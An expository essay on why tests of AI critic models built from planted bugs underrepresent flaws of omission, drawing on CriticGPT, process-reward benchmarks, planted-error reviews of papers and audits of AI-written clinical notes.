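# Why tests of AI critics built on planted bugs underrepresent flaws of omission

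## What an omission flaw is and how AI critics are tested

An AI critic is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it and reports flaws in the answer. The answer may be a summary, a medical note or a few hundred lines of code, and often another model wrote it. The critic's report is meant to help a person, or another model acting as judge, decide whether to accept the answer.

Much of the training of language models relies on people who compare answers and mark the better one, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works only while those people can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, which is why developers need critics. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of short summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than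 people who worked alone. This approach assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. OpenAI later applied it to code with CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Models can also do the judging themselves. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave nominally weaker models the patches (proposed changes to a program) that stronger coding agents had written, and had them answer "accept", "reject" or "uncertain".

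### One function, two flaws

Here are two attempts at a function that deletes a user account.

```python
# Specification: delete the account named by account_id.
# Only the account's owner or an administrator may do this.

# Wrong-record version
def delete_account(requester, account_id):
    if requester.id != account_id and not requester.is_admin:
        raise PermissionError
    accounts.delete(requester.id)

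# Unchecked version
def delete_account(requester, account_id):
    accounts.delete(account_id)
```

The wrong-record version checks who is asking and then deletes that person's account. Owners who close their own accounts won't notice a problem, but an administrator who tries to delete someone else's account will lose their own. This is a commission flaw, meaning that something present in the work is wrong. A reviewer can point to the error in the last line, where `requester.id` should be `account_id`.

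The unchecked version deletes the right account for anyone who asks. No line in it is wrong, but it has an omission flaw, which means it lacks something the task requires. This particular flaw is common enough to have its own entry, *Missing Authorization*, in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry covers any product that performs no authorization check when someone tries to reach a resource or perform an action. In Glexia's *CWE-862*, a third-party listing of the catalogue, the next entry covers products that perform the check incorrectly.

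The unchecked version takes `requester` as an input but never uses it, which may make an attentive reader wonder why. The unused input is a surviving trace, meaning something that remains elsewhere in a document after someone removes an item from it. If `requester` were removed too, nothing on the page would suggest a gap. Nearby text can also hide a gap. In one task from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described behaviour that the code did not implement.

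A critic's report of the missing check is also harder to confirm than its report of the wrong record. A person can confirm the wrong record by reading one line, but to confirm the missing check, they have to rule out that it happens somewhere else, perhaps in the web server code that calls the function. The assumption that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it is therefore weaker for omissions, though it probably still holds.

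### Missing by what standard?

The unchecked function also sends no farewell email and keeps no log of what it deleted. These would be flaws only if something required the email or the log. Some philosophers use "omission" more broadly. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, stipulates that it refers to any action or event that does not occur. By that definition, every piece of work omits infinitely many things, and a critic that reported them all would be useless.

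In ordinary judgement, people are more selective about which omissions they count as causes. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) gives the example of a woman who agrees to water a friend's plant while the friend is away for the weekend, but doesn't, and the plant dies. People say her failure killed the plant, but nobody blames George Bush, who didn't water it either. The paper's experiments suggest that a norm makes the difference. In one experiment, a player in an invented ball game fails to warn a teammate about an opponent, who then knocks the teammate out. Participants read one of two versions with the same silence and the same consequence, but different rules about talking. When the rules allowed the two to talk, 72% said the silence caused the teammate to go out, compared with 24% when the rules forbade it.

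For a piece of work, the norm can come from a specification, a source document or professional practice. In *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control*, Ram Chillarege, who developed a widely used bug classification scheme at IBM, counts any necessary departure from a "record of intent" as a defect. This record is a requirement or design that people have agreed on and frozen. Where the record doesn't cover something, professional practice supplies the norm. If the specification above had stopped after its first sentence, most engineers would still object to the missing check, but their objection would be open to argument, since the function might belong to a maintenance script that only administrators can run.

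Whether an omission is a flaw can depend on the question. Saunders and colleagues illustrate their critique task with a story set in the video game Minecraft and the instruction to summarise its setting. The answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that it should mention the video game, which is right because the reader asked about the setting. If the instruction had been to summarise the king's character, leaving out the video game would have been fine.

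Short texts leave things out on purpose, so it is hard to decide which omissions are flaws. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, test whether models notice when a clinical note lacks a fact that came up in the consultation. They use the transcript as the standard and acknowledge that it is stricter than good clinical practice, since a concise note can legitimately omit some of what was said. When two frontier models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed with a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.66, though the pair of graders and the set of items also changed. A critic may therefore correctly report that a fact is missing but be wrong that it matters.

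### A working rule for borderline cases

Most flaws are easy to classify as omissions or commissions. For the rest, a workable rule is to consider the smallest repair that would bring the work up to its standard. The flaw is an omission if that repair only adds material, and a commission if it has to change or delete what is already there. This rule gives the expected result for the account function, since the wrong-record version needs one expression changed and the unchecked version needs two lines added.

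The idea dates back to at least 1992, when Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, had programmers classify each bug by its fix and mark whether something had been missing or incorrect. *On Defect Taxonomies*, a draft teaching page from Freie Universität Berlin, defines a defect as a deviation from the nearest correct document, which is a good reason to look for the smallest repair.

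If a programmer deletes a null check, a line that guards against an empty value, the resulting flaw is an omission because the repair puts the line back. Deleting the line may sound like commission, but the rule depends only on the state of the work, not on how it got that way. This is convenient for testing, because a tester who wants an omission in finished work will usually have to delete something.

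Omissions like the missing null check are also hard to locate. The program will crash further down, at a line that uses the empty value, and a critic may well quote that line even though nothing is wrong with it. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016) faced this problem in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, where they scored tools that rank lines of code by how suspicious they look. Missing code left no faulty line to rank, so they gave credit for the statement just after the gap. This rule was too narrow for one real bug, where the missing condition could have gone in any of three places, so they had to accept all three.

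A condition that covers only three of the four cases it should cover is harder to classify. Under the repair rule, it is an omission if the programmer can add the fourth case and leave the rest alone, but often a repair of about the same size would rewrite the condition instead. Guo and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to reject any value other than true or false for a certain kind of database query. The coding agent added a guard that rejected values not in `(True, False)`, but Python treats the integer 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still gets through. Guo and colleagues label this an omission because the patch lacks behaviour the task required. By the repair rule it is a commission, because the guard is present but wrong, and the natural repair replaces it with a test of the value's type.

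Either label is defensible, but comparing numbers across studies is a problem when the studies draw the line in different places. The same problem arises in medicine, where *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in AI-written clinical notes, compares its counts with those of earlier audits. One of those audits has a "partially correct" class that includes both omissions and wrong output, and nobody can separate the two after the fact.

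A true statement can also mislead because a caveat is absent. American securities law calls this a half-truth. According to SCOTUSblog's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P*, the US Supreme Court held unanimously in April 2024 that a rule against misleading statements to investors does not cover "pure omissions", though it does cover half-truths. In the comparison SCOTUSblog quotes from the opinion, a child who keeps quiet about eating a whole cake commits a pure omission, and a child who admits only to having had dessert tells a half-truth. Adding a few words would repair the half-truth, so it counts as an omission flaw, like the unchecked function. But a critic reviewing a half-truth has a sentence to quote and object to.

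The rule's main weakness is that it depends on the repair, while a critic has only the text to work with. This difference matters most for a critic such as McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT, whose comments are attached to quoted passages of the answer.

Counting changed lines is not a reliable way to apply the rule either. Bellucci and Portaluri (2010), in *System and Process for Automatic Calculation of Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) Fields*, an IBM patent application, propose calling a defect "missing" when the fix inserts more lines than it modifies and deletes together, and "incorrect" when it modifies more lines than it inserts and deletes. If the fix for the wrong-record version corrects one line and adds a two-line comment explaining the change, it inserts two lines and modifies one, so the flaw is classed as "missing". If the fix for the unchecked version wraps its only working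 line in an `if`, it inserts one line and modifies another by re-indenting it. The count is tied, so the flaw fits no class.

A person therefore has to apply the rule, and some cases will stay unsettled. Two repairs of similar size may lead to different answers, or a sentence on the page may mislead because of what it leaves out. The sensible course is to mark such flaws as borderline and report results with and without them.

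### How a test keeps score

To know what a critic should find, a tester needs work whose flaws are already known. One way to get it is to introduce flaws on purpose, which are called planted flaws. Natural flaws are those that arise in the ordinary course of producing the work. Saunders and colleagues used both natural flaws in summaries and flaws that writers planted to mislead the reader.

Recall is the share of the known flaws that a critic reports. Some papers use other names. Guo and colleagues measure "catch", the share of defective patches that a reviewer rejects, and McAleese and colleagues rate "critique-bug inclusion", whether a critique mentions a particular bug. A critic can get perfect recall by objecting to everything, so recall should be read alongside the false-alarm rate, which is how often a critic reports a flaw in work that has none. Some set-ups make false alarms unavoidable.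 Saunders and colleagues, for example, forced their model to critique even perfect answers, and used a separate yes-or-no score to decide whether a critique was worth asking for.

The fairest way to test for false alarms is to have the critic review a clean twin, the same piece of work without the planted flaw. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) provides a clear example. The model under test reviews a list of acceptable answers in three versions: one correct, one with two wrong entries added, and one with two right entries deleted. Any objection to the correct version is a false alarm.

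Counting omissions also requires a reference list of what the work must contain. For the account function, the list might consist of finding the account, confirming that the requester may delete it, deleting it, and reporting any failure. If the list omits the second item, the missing permission check doesn't affect the score, however serious it is.

The way the tester words the question also matters. An open question asks whether anything is missing, without naming candidates. A closed check asks about one named item, such as whether a function confirms that the requester may delete the account. Fox and colleagues hypothesise that an open question gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. A closed check gives the model something specific to look for, but only if somebody has already thought of the item.

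Humans have a related difficulty. Experiments going back decades have found that people and other animals learn a rule more easily when the presence of a feature signals it than when the absence of one does. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect.

All of this bears on how to read a critic's score. Write *w* for the share of omissions among the flaws in a test, and let the critic have one recall for commissions and another for omissions. Then

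overall recall = (1 − *w*) × recall on commissions + *w* × recall on omissions.

Suppose a critic finds 90% of commission flaws and 20% of omission flaws. On a test with 90 planted commissions and 10 planted omissions, it finds 83 of the 100 flaws. In ordinary work where 60 of every 100 flaws are omissions, the same critic finds only 48 of every 100. Nobody could predict the second result from the first alone. To infer from a score on planted flaws how much missing work a critic would notice, we need to know how many omissions the tests contain, how many real work contains, and how well critics find them.

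## How tests with planted flaws are built, and where omissions drop out

For their 2022 experiments, Saunders and colleagues paid contractors to write summaries with known flaws. Each contractor wrote an honest summary of some aspect of a passage, and a second summary that was clearly wrong but in a way that would take a reader a long time to notice. The instructions called for different kinds of flaw. An accuracy flaw, or flaw of commission, contradicts the passage somewhere that is hard to find, while a coverage flaw, or flaw of omission, leaves out an important detail that is easy to overlook. The contractors also wrote down the critique they had in mind, usually one per summary, which gave the researchers a record of what a critic should find.

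Other contractors then looked for flaws in the misleading summaries, either alone or with the help of eight model-written critiques. They found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without, give or take about five points. The people who had written the misleading summaries checked the contractors' critiques, accepting 71% of those from assisted contractors and 73% of those from unassisted contractors, so the extra finds don't seem to come from people approving whatever the model suggested.

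The 45% covers all the planted flaws together, so it doesn't show whether the critiques helped as much with missing details as with false statements. Most of the critiques the model wrote concerned coverage, and coverage critiques also increased the most when people had help. But a large number of coverage critiques doesn't imply high recall. A summary of a few sentences always leaves something out, so a model could write many true comments about missing details and still overlook the one that a contractor deliberately hid. The biggest gain from assistance was also in minor flaws.

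Saunders and colleagues also tried a version in which contractors had to quote evidence for each critique, highlighting words in the summary for accuracy critiques and words in the source passage for coverage critiques. Contractors could therefore mark a missing detail in the source, even though it left nothing to mark in the summary. A reviewer of the account function from the previous section could similarly highlight the specification's second sentence, which limits who may delete an account. If the specification lacked that sentence, the reviewer would have nothing to highlight in either the specification or the code.

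The same study includes an artificial task where omissions are trivial to score. A model sorts a list of words alphabetically, and a valid critique names a missing word, an extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order. A short program can check any such critique because the original list is a complete reference list, which real tasks rarely have.

### Tampering with code

CriticGPT came two years later and dealt mainly with code. McAleese and colleagues started from requests and replies in OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT and kept those where at least half the lines of the reply were Python. From each reply they took the largest block of code and discarded the rest. This already limits which omissions the test can include, because some belong in the text around the code. If a reply should have warned that a script overwrites files, for example, the warning would normally be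 in that discarded text.

Contractors then edited the code to introduce a subtle bug and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had to confirm that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the models to find. They updated the critic twice during the work, so later bugs were tested against newer versions.

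The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three from models and one consisting of the contractor's own notes on the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed any severe problems or invented any problems. McAleese and colleagues used the overall ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique. They then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

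CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, and to get longer critiques, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure. It forces the model to open a new quotation, samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two with the highest reward scores, and repeats this for four rounds. The first round yields four candidates and each later round yields eight, which makes 28. The procedure then picks the candidate with the highest value of

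reward score + *λ* × number of quoted passages,

where *λ* sets how much each further quotation is worth. In the version behind most of the results, a critique quoted four passages on average.

A comment about something missing therefore has to quote something present, and the search favours critiques that quote more. The quoting rule makes omissions awkward to report, but not impossible. In one published sample, the line `c, _ = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(m)` encrypts a message and discards the authentication tag, which a recipient needs to detect tampering. CriticGPT quotes the line and comments that the code doesn't verify the message's integrity. The discarded tag is a visible sign of the omission, like the unused `requester` in the account function. In another sample, CriticGPT attaches a comment about missing error handling to the line that encodes the message. Most omissions in code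 probably have a nearby line that a comment could quote. McAleese and colleagues don't measure how many omissions go unreported because of the quoting rule.

### Why testers plant flaws

Comparing two critiques of an ordinary answer is hard because a contractor has to work out whether an obscure complaint is right and whether both critics overlooked something worse. Style also sways contractors, and many answers contain no serious flaw. A planted bug gives them something definite to check. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed with each other more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about its other qualities. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug.

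McAleese and colleagues also found that critics trained only on untampered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs than critics trained with planted bugs, according to automated ratings by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that the contractors' disagreements had made the reward model worse. A developer who stopped planting bugs for the sake of realism might therefore get a critic that finds fewer flaws of every kind.

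AI judges, like people, agree less about general complaints than about planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and had three models judge the resulting reviews. The judges' votes on whether a review had found a planted error correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, but their votes on whether a general complaint about an unaltered paper was justified correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58.

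Planted flaws may not resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs have a quite different distribution from the natural errors of language models. To see how much this mattered, they used both the planted bugs, called Human Inserted Bugs, and a set called Human Detected Bugs, which came from ordinary labelling work in which a rater had given ChatGPT's code a low score and described a clear problem. The planted bugs were more severe on average than the detected ones and harder for people to catch.

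Compared with ChatGPT, the version of CriticGPT without the search procedure did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer in the planted set. They don't name those types, so missing checks may or may not be among them. But a shortage of planted omissions could do harm in this way, because if contractors seldom plant missing checks, a critic trained on their bugs is rarely rewarded for mentioning one.

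The natural set is biased too, because it contains only bugs that a rater noticed, and raters miss many. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review answers that a first rater had called flawless, then showed contractors the cases where it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, the contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. If people overlook missing things more often than wrong ones, the natural set will also contain too few omissions. Results on human-detected bugs are therefore a weak check on whether planted bugs underrepresent omissions.

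### Skipped steps and altered papers

Process reward models are critics that score every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark for such models, uses naturally occurring flaws instead of planted ones. According to *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each of the benchmark's 3,400 cases pairs a problem with a solution that a language model wrote, and human experts marked the earliest wrong step, if there was one. A critic has to name that step or confirm that every step is correct. Natural flaws can include skipped steps, but a critic can report a gap only by marking a step next to it as wrong.

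She and colleagues give an example in which the problem defines an emirp as a number that becomes a prime when its digits are reversed, and asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. Step 7 of the solution states that 19 is prime but doesn't reverse it. Step 8 reverses 23 to get 32, which is not prime, and correctly concludes that 23 is not an emirp. But the correct answer is 19, because reversing it gives 91, which is 7 × 13.

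Two reward models gave step 8 scores of 0.99 and 0.86, where 1 means certainly correct. She and colleagues' own model, which writes out an analysis before its verdict, gave the step 0.05, and its analysis included the objection that the solution hadn't properly checked the smaller primes. A critic that verifies each written statement will pass this solution, because the flaw is a missing statement. She and colleagues picked this example to show their model at its best, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The omission is also easier to catch than many, because the skipped check leads to a wrong final answer, which a critic could discover by solving the problem itself.

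Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, planted errors in reasoning and, unusually, included a class for missing material. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to maths problems to contain a particular kind of error, with separate instructions for each kind. One of their nine classes, "prerequisite sensitivity", covers solutions that lack a necessary premise, assumption or condition. It has 756 of the 6,216 cases, or about 12%. The definition also mentions "prerequisite mistakes", so some of the 756 may have a wrong premise rather than a missing one.

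Missing premises may be harder for models to detect than false or inconsistent steps. Song and colleagues use a normalised score based on F1, a measure that combines recall with precision. Open-source process reward models averaged 54.4 on missing premises and 60.0 on the four classes of false or inconsistent steps. People scored 81.6 and 84.3, a gap about half as large. But the models averaged only 50.5 on redundant steps, which are present in the text, so absence is not the only thing that makes a flaw hard to find. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

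Research papers are longer, so more can be missing from them. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A model listed each paper's main claims, then altered one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. In a paper about reviewers who collude to be assigned each other's papers, the model changed a formula for matching reviewers to papers. The original formula doubled a reviewer's matching score for a paper they bid on. The altered one added only 0.1, too little to support the paper's claim that the collusion works. FLAWS contains 713 such pairs of paper and error. The best critic, GPT-5, found 39% of the errors when it could return up to ten suspect excerpts per paper.

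The closest category to omission in FLAWS is "incorrect or incomplete analysis", which has 97 of the 713 errors and doesn't separate incorrect analyses from incomplete ones. Xi and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier test that planted "limitations", including a lack of thorough ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. They wanted errors that would invalidate a paper's claims, and they regard many limitations as less serious than that. This aim is reasonable, but it excludes some omissions because they aren't severe enough.

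Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors fall into four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues) and three levels of severity, with 33 sub-types in all. The paper gives an example of every sub-type, and three of these delete something:

- The phrase "Schechter-like" disappears from the description of a model taken from another paper.
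- A sentence about constraints on dark matter loses the words "for several leptonic channels".
- A formula loses the term −8.7.

Another sub-type has the name "prefactor / normalisation drop", but in its example the edit adds a factor of one half.

By the repair rule, those three deletions are omission flaws. But each leaves behind a sentence or formula that is now wrong, vague or too broad, so a knowledgeable reviewer can quote it and object. That makes them closer to half-truths than to a missing experiment. Such deletions also probably make up well under a quarter of the 357 errors. Their sub-types belong to three of the twelve combinations of type and severity. Those three combinations account for 89 errors, and each also includes other sub-types.

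A control is the comparison an experiment needs before its result means anything, so a paper without one has a textbook flaw of omission. Zubeldia and colleagues leave missing controls out of their test, along with the adequacy of experiments, novelty and significance, because these are harder to quantify and generally lack a clear ground truth. They warn readers not to treat the results as a measure of overall review quality.

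Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, found 71% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers, the best result on that set. Its instructions have a lot in common with the list of planted errors. For example, it checks whether numbers in the abstract match the body, whether table rows add up and whether percentages sum to 100, and the planted numerical errors break the same rules. It also looks for "phantom evidence", meaning results that a paper mentions but never presents, which is one of the planted sub-types. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't fit the system to these papers, since they froze it the day before the papers appeared and tuned nothing in response to the results. Still, the score mostly reflects how well the system finds kinds of error that its makers had already thought of, and being good at noticing missing controls would not raise it.

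MEDEC is a comparable benchmark in medicine, made up of clinical texts with planted errors. Its error categories are diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy and the organism behind an infection. Every error replaces a correct item with a wrong one, so the scheme doesn't cover omissions, such as a note that never mentions a patient's allergy.

| Test | What the testers edit | What counts as a hit | Whether omissions have a label |
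|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Nothing; contractors write misleading summaries from scratch | The summary's writer judges that a critique covers the intended flaw | Critiques have a "coverage" label, but the recall figure is not split by type |
| McAleese and colleagues | Python code that a model wrote | A contractor rates whether the critique mentions the bug | No |
| ProcessBench | Nothing; the flaws are natural | The critic names the earliest wrong step | No |
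| Song and colleagues | Correct solutions to maths problems | The critic's verdict on each step matches the label | Yes, in a class that also includes mistaken premises |
| Xi and colleagues | Passages that support a paper's main claims | An excerpt from the critic matches an affected passage | Only as part of "incorrect or incomplete analysis" |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | One short passage for each error | A majority of three model judges finds the error in the review | A few sub-types are deletions, with no separate score |
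| MEDEC | Clinical facts in a note | The critic identifies the faulty sentence | No |

### Where omissions get lost

The choice of edit probably matters most. Song and colleagues have 756 cases of missing or mistaken premises because they created a class for them and made every class of error about the same size. Their 12% share therefore doesn't estimate how often real solutions lack a premise. McAleese and colleagues describe no quota for kinds of bug, so the mix depended on their contractors' habits. The word "insert" may also lead people to add or alter something rather than remove it, though that is a guess. Xi and colleagues favoured such edits more strongly by telling the model to return a modified passage almost identical to the original, which suits a changed formula much better than a missing paragraph.

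A tester who deletes a check to plant a bug also risks planting nothing, because the check may have been redundant. Ruling that out takes the same search of the program as confirming that a check is missing. Changing an operator in otherwise correct code does create a bug, so a contractor who has to produce many subtle bugs has good reason to change operators instead of deleting checks.

Testers usually verify a planted flaw before using it, and this check can raise or lower the share of omissions in the test. The rule that a critic must miss the bug at least once in three attempts should raise it, if critics are bad at finding omissions. Xi and colleagues used a stricter rule. They had the model that planted an error look for it in the altered paper, and discarded the error if the model found it. Of the errors that GPT-5 planted, 46.5% survived this filter overall, but 66% survived in the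 category of incorrect or incomplete analysis. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 56% and 67%. Incomplete analyses may explain the higher survival rates, but the category also contains incorrect ones, and the figures don't separate the two.

Other checks work against omissions. Xi and colleagues also rejected any edit that merely exposed a weakness the paper already had, and required that a reader could identify the error from the text alone. People who inspected a sample of the remaining errors judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's valid. The few they rejected restated assumptions, reframed simplifications or pointed to limitations that were already implicit. An edit that removed the justification for an assumption could easily look like one of these. Whether a paper should include something is often arguable, so a filter for indisputable errors will tend to remove omissions.

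Requiring critics to locate each flaw also limits what they can report, even when the test does contain omissions. A process reward model can only score the steps that are present, so it has to give a low score to a step that relies on the missing one, even if everything in that step is true. The experts who labelled ProcessBench also had to pick an existing step to blame. Two careful critics might blame different steps for the same gap, and only one would get credit.

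Matching is the last stage, and here the tests differ a great deal. Xi and colleagues compare the excerpts that a critic returns with the passages that the error affects. For an excerpt *x* and an affected passage *y*, they calculate

similarity = 1 − (number of word edits that turn *x* into *y*) ÷ (number of words in the longer of the two),

and count a hit if the result is above 0.5 for the two texts, or for one text and a run of sentences from the other. They also count a hit if a judge model decides that the two come from the same part of the paper. The critic's explanation plays no part. In the paper about colluding reviewers, Grok 4 got credit because the sixth of its seven excerpts contained the altered formula, with a similarity of 0.62. A critic that explained the problem perfectly but quoted the wrong paragraph would have got none.

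This works well for altered text, where the automatic verdict matched the human one in 246 of the 253 cases on which two annotators agreed. A deletion would be harder to score, because the altered passage may be only the sentence next to the gap, or nothing at all. Xi and colleagues partly remedy this by having a model list other passages that the edit has made wrong, so that a critic can score by quoting one of those. If somebody deleted the description of a control group, for example, the list might include the conclusion that depended on it. But a critic might reasonably quote the part of the methods section where the description should have been, and it would score only if that passage were on the list.

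This matching problem doesn't arise when the judge works from a description of the flaw. McAleese and colleagues' contractors read an account of the bug and decide whether the critique mentions it. Zubeldia and colleagues' three judge models read a record of the planted error alongside the review. Both methods let the judge credit a comment such as "the code never checks who is asking" wherever the critic attaches it. Testers already use such descriptions, though for other reasons.

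### Deleting a check is also planting a bug

A tester can plant a flaw by deleting something, so tests with planted flaws can include omissions. For example, deleting two lines from a correct version would produce the unchecked account function, and the correct version would serve as the clean twin. Saunders and colleagues asked for omissions in summaries, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o produce solutions without a needed premise, and other researchers have built whole tests by deletion, which a later section describes. Planting flaws therefore doesn't by itself make a test feature-positive, a term borrowed from the feature-positive effect for tests that can only measure whether critics notice what is present.

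Testers who plant flaws mostly alter what is already there, and several then ask critics to point to the alteration. They can change both habits without losing the advantages of planting. Testers can describe a deleted check just as they can a changed operator, so raters still have something definite to agree on.

One limit is almost inherent in tests by deletion, because a tester can delete only what somebody wrote. If a team never thought of a control, no version of their paper contains it, and there is nothing to remove. The tester could delete a control from another team's paper, but somebody had to think of that control too. Tests by deletion therefore draw on the omissions that are easiest to imagine, and critics may do better on these than on omissions nobody had in mind.

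It's hard to say how far present tests lean towards commission, because most of these papers don't report what share of their planted flaws are deletions. Song and colleagues come closest, with their 12%. Xi and colleagues report the 97 errors in their mixed category, and Zubeldia and colleagues describe their sub-types without saying how often each one occurs. Both teams have released their planted errors, so readers could count the deletions themselves. They could do the same for Saunders and colleagues, who released the misleading summaries along with the intended flaws. McAleese and colleagues report no share and haven't released their data, so outsiders can't calculate one for CriticGPT.

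Readers can infer little about omissions from an overall score without knowing the share of omissions in the test, and when that share is small, they may be able to infer nothing. As before, *R* is a critic's overall recall and *w* is the share of omissions. A critic that finds no omissions can still reach *R* if its recall on commissions is *R* ÷ (1 − *w*), which is possible if *w* is at most 1 − *R*. A critic that finds every omission needs a recall of only (*R* − *w*) ÷ (1 − *w*) on commissions, which is possible if *w* is at most *R*. When *w* meets both conditions, the overall score is consistent with any recall on omissions from 0 to 100%. In FLAWS, GPT-5's recall was 39%. Even if all 97 errors in the mixed category were omissions, *w* would be about 14%, so GPT-5 could have found all of them or none.

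## How often real failures are omissions

What a critic's score means for ordinary work depends on how many real flaws are omissions. Researchers have counted real flaws by type in code from AI agents and in clinical notes drafted by AI, and have scored the omissions in chatbots' medical advice. Omissions are the largest class in most of the counts, but their share ranges from under a quarter to nearly nine tenths.

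### Patches from coding agents

Guo and colleagues collected 154 attempts at SWE-bench tasks by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects. They deleted any tests the model had added and ran the official ones, which the model hadn't seen. The official tests include some that fail on the original program and should pass after a correct fix, and some that already pass and should keep passing.

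The agent failed in 101 of the 154 attempts. Guo and colleagues class 76 of the failures (75%) as omissions, meaning a missing branch, implementation or check, and 9 as regressions, which break something that used to work. In the other 16, the agent submitted no code changes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 44 of 59 attempts. Of those failures, 33 (also 75%) were omissions and only one was a regression.

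An empty submission lacks everything the task required, so it is also an omission under the repair rule. Including the 16 empty submissions raises GPT-5.4's share of omissions from 89% (76 of 85) to 91%. But a short script can reject an empty patch, so a critic's skill hardly matters in these cases. The number of empty submissions also depends on the set-up, which allowed each agent only 12 turns. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used all 12 to read and search, and never edited a file. It submitted nothing in 97 of 120 attempts, and all 23 patches it did submit were correct.

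The labels are a bigger problem. Every task asks for behaviour that the program lacks, so after a failed fix the behaviour is still missing, whatever the agent did wrong. A forgotten branch and a new branch with the wrong operator would fail the same tests. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they told the two apart, and they count the Django guard from the first section as an omission, though it is present but wrong. So some of the 76 are probably commission flaws by the repair rule. Finding out how many would mean rereading the patches. The low number of regressions is easier to trust, because the tests detect them directly.

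Engineers who plant faults in human-written programs faced the same question much earlier. To learn how to inject realistic faults, Durães and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, sorted faults from the field by whether a construct was missing, wrong or extraneous. Just and colleagues (2014) compared real faults with artificial ones made by small automatic edits, and found that some real faults have no artificial counterpart. Proportions from human-written programs may not hold for coding agents, but testers of AI critics could likewise count natural flaws first and then plant flaws in similar proportions.

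### Clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of errors.

The 54% comes from *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), a test of two commercial scribes. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A medical resident and a researcher read each script aloud to the scribe as doctor and patient, and the residents then looked for errors in the draft notes. Two reviewers sorted the 127 errors in the 44 notes by type. Omissions were 55 of the 66 errors by one product (83%) and 33 of the 61 by the other (54%). About two thirds of the gap between these percentages comes from irrelevant or misplaced text, which was much more common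 in the second product's notes.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 11 scripts, and they may also be too low. Biro and colleagues point out that a clinician has to remember the conversation to notice an omission, but can spot a wrong statement by reading the note. If the residents worked from memory, they probably missed more omissions than wrong statements.

The highest figure is from *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), in which 86.3% of errors were omissions, 10.5% were additions and 3.2% were incorrect facts. ChatGPT-4 wrote three versions of the note for each of 14 simulated consultations, working from transcripts. Two raters checked the notes against clinical experts' lists of what each should contain, and found an average of 23.6 errors per case.

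The prompt was a one-line request for a clinical note in a standard format, with no instruction on how much detail to include, while the experts' lists were long. Some omissions were serious, such as the recommendation to admit a patient with pneumonia to hospital. Others involved routine details, such as a patient's lack of appetite.

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five digital scribes. Omissions averaged 76.3% of errors. Dividing each product's average omission rate by its average error rate gives shares between 74% and 80%, so this share varied much less among the five products than between the two in Biro and colleagues' study.

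This audit doesn't independently confirm the ChatGPT-4 result, because it reused the recordings and checklists from that work. Checking notes against a list also tends to catch omissions more readily than invented details. Raters check for every item the note could lack, but they count an invented detail only if they happen to notice it.

### Why one census found so few

*One note in three* reports a far lower share of omissions. It covers 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted. Of the 618 errors that remained after checking, 143 (23.1%) were omissions, 33.5% were wrong output and 29.3% were additions.

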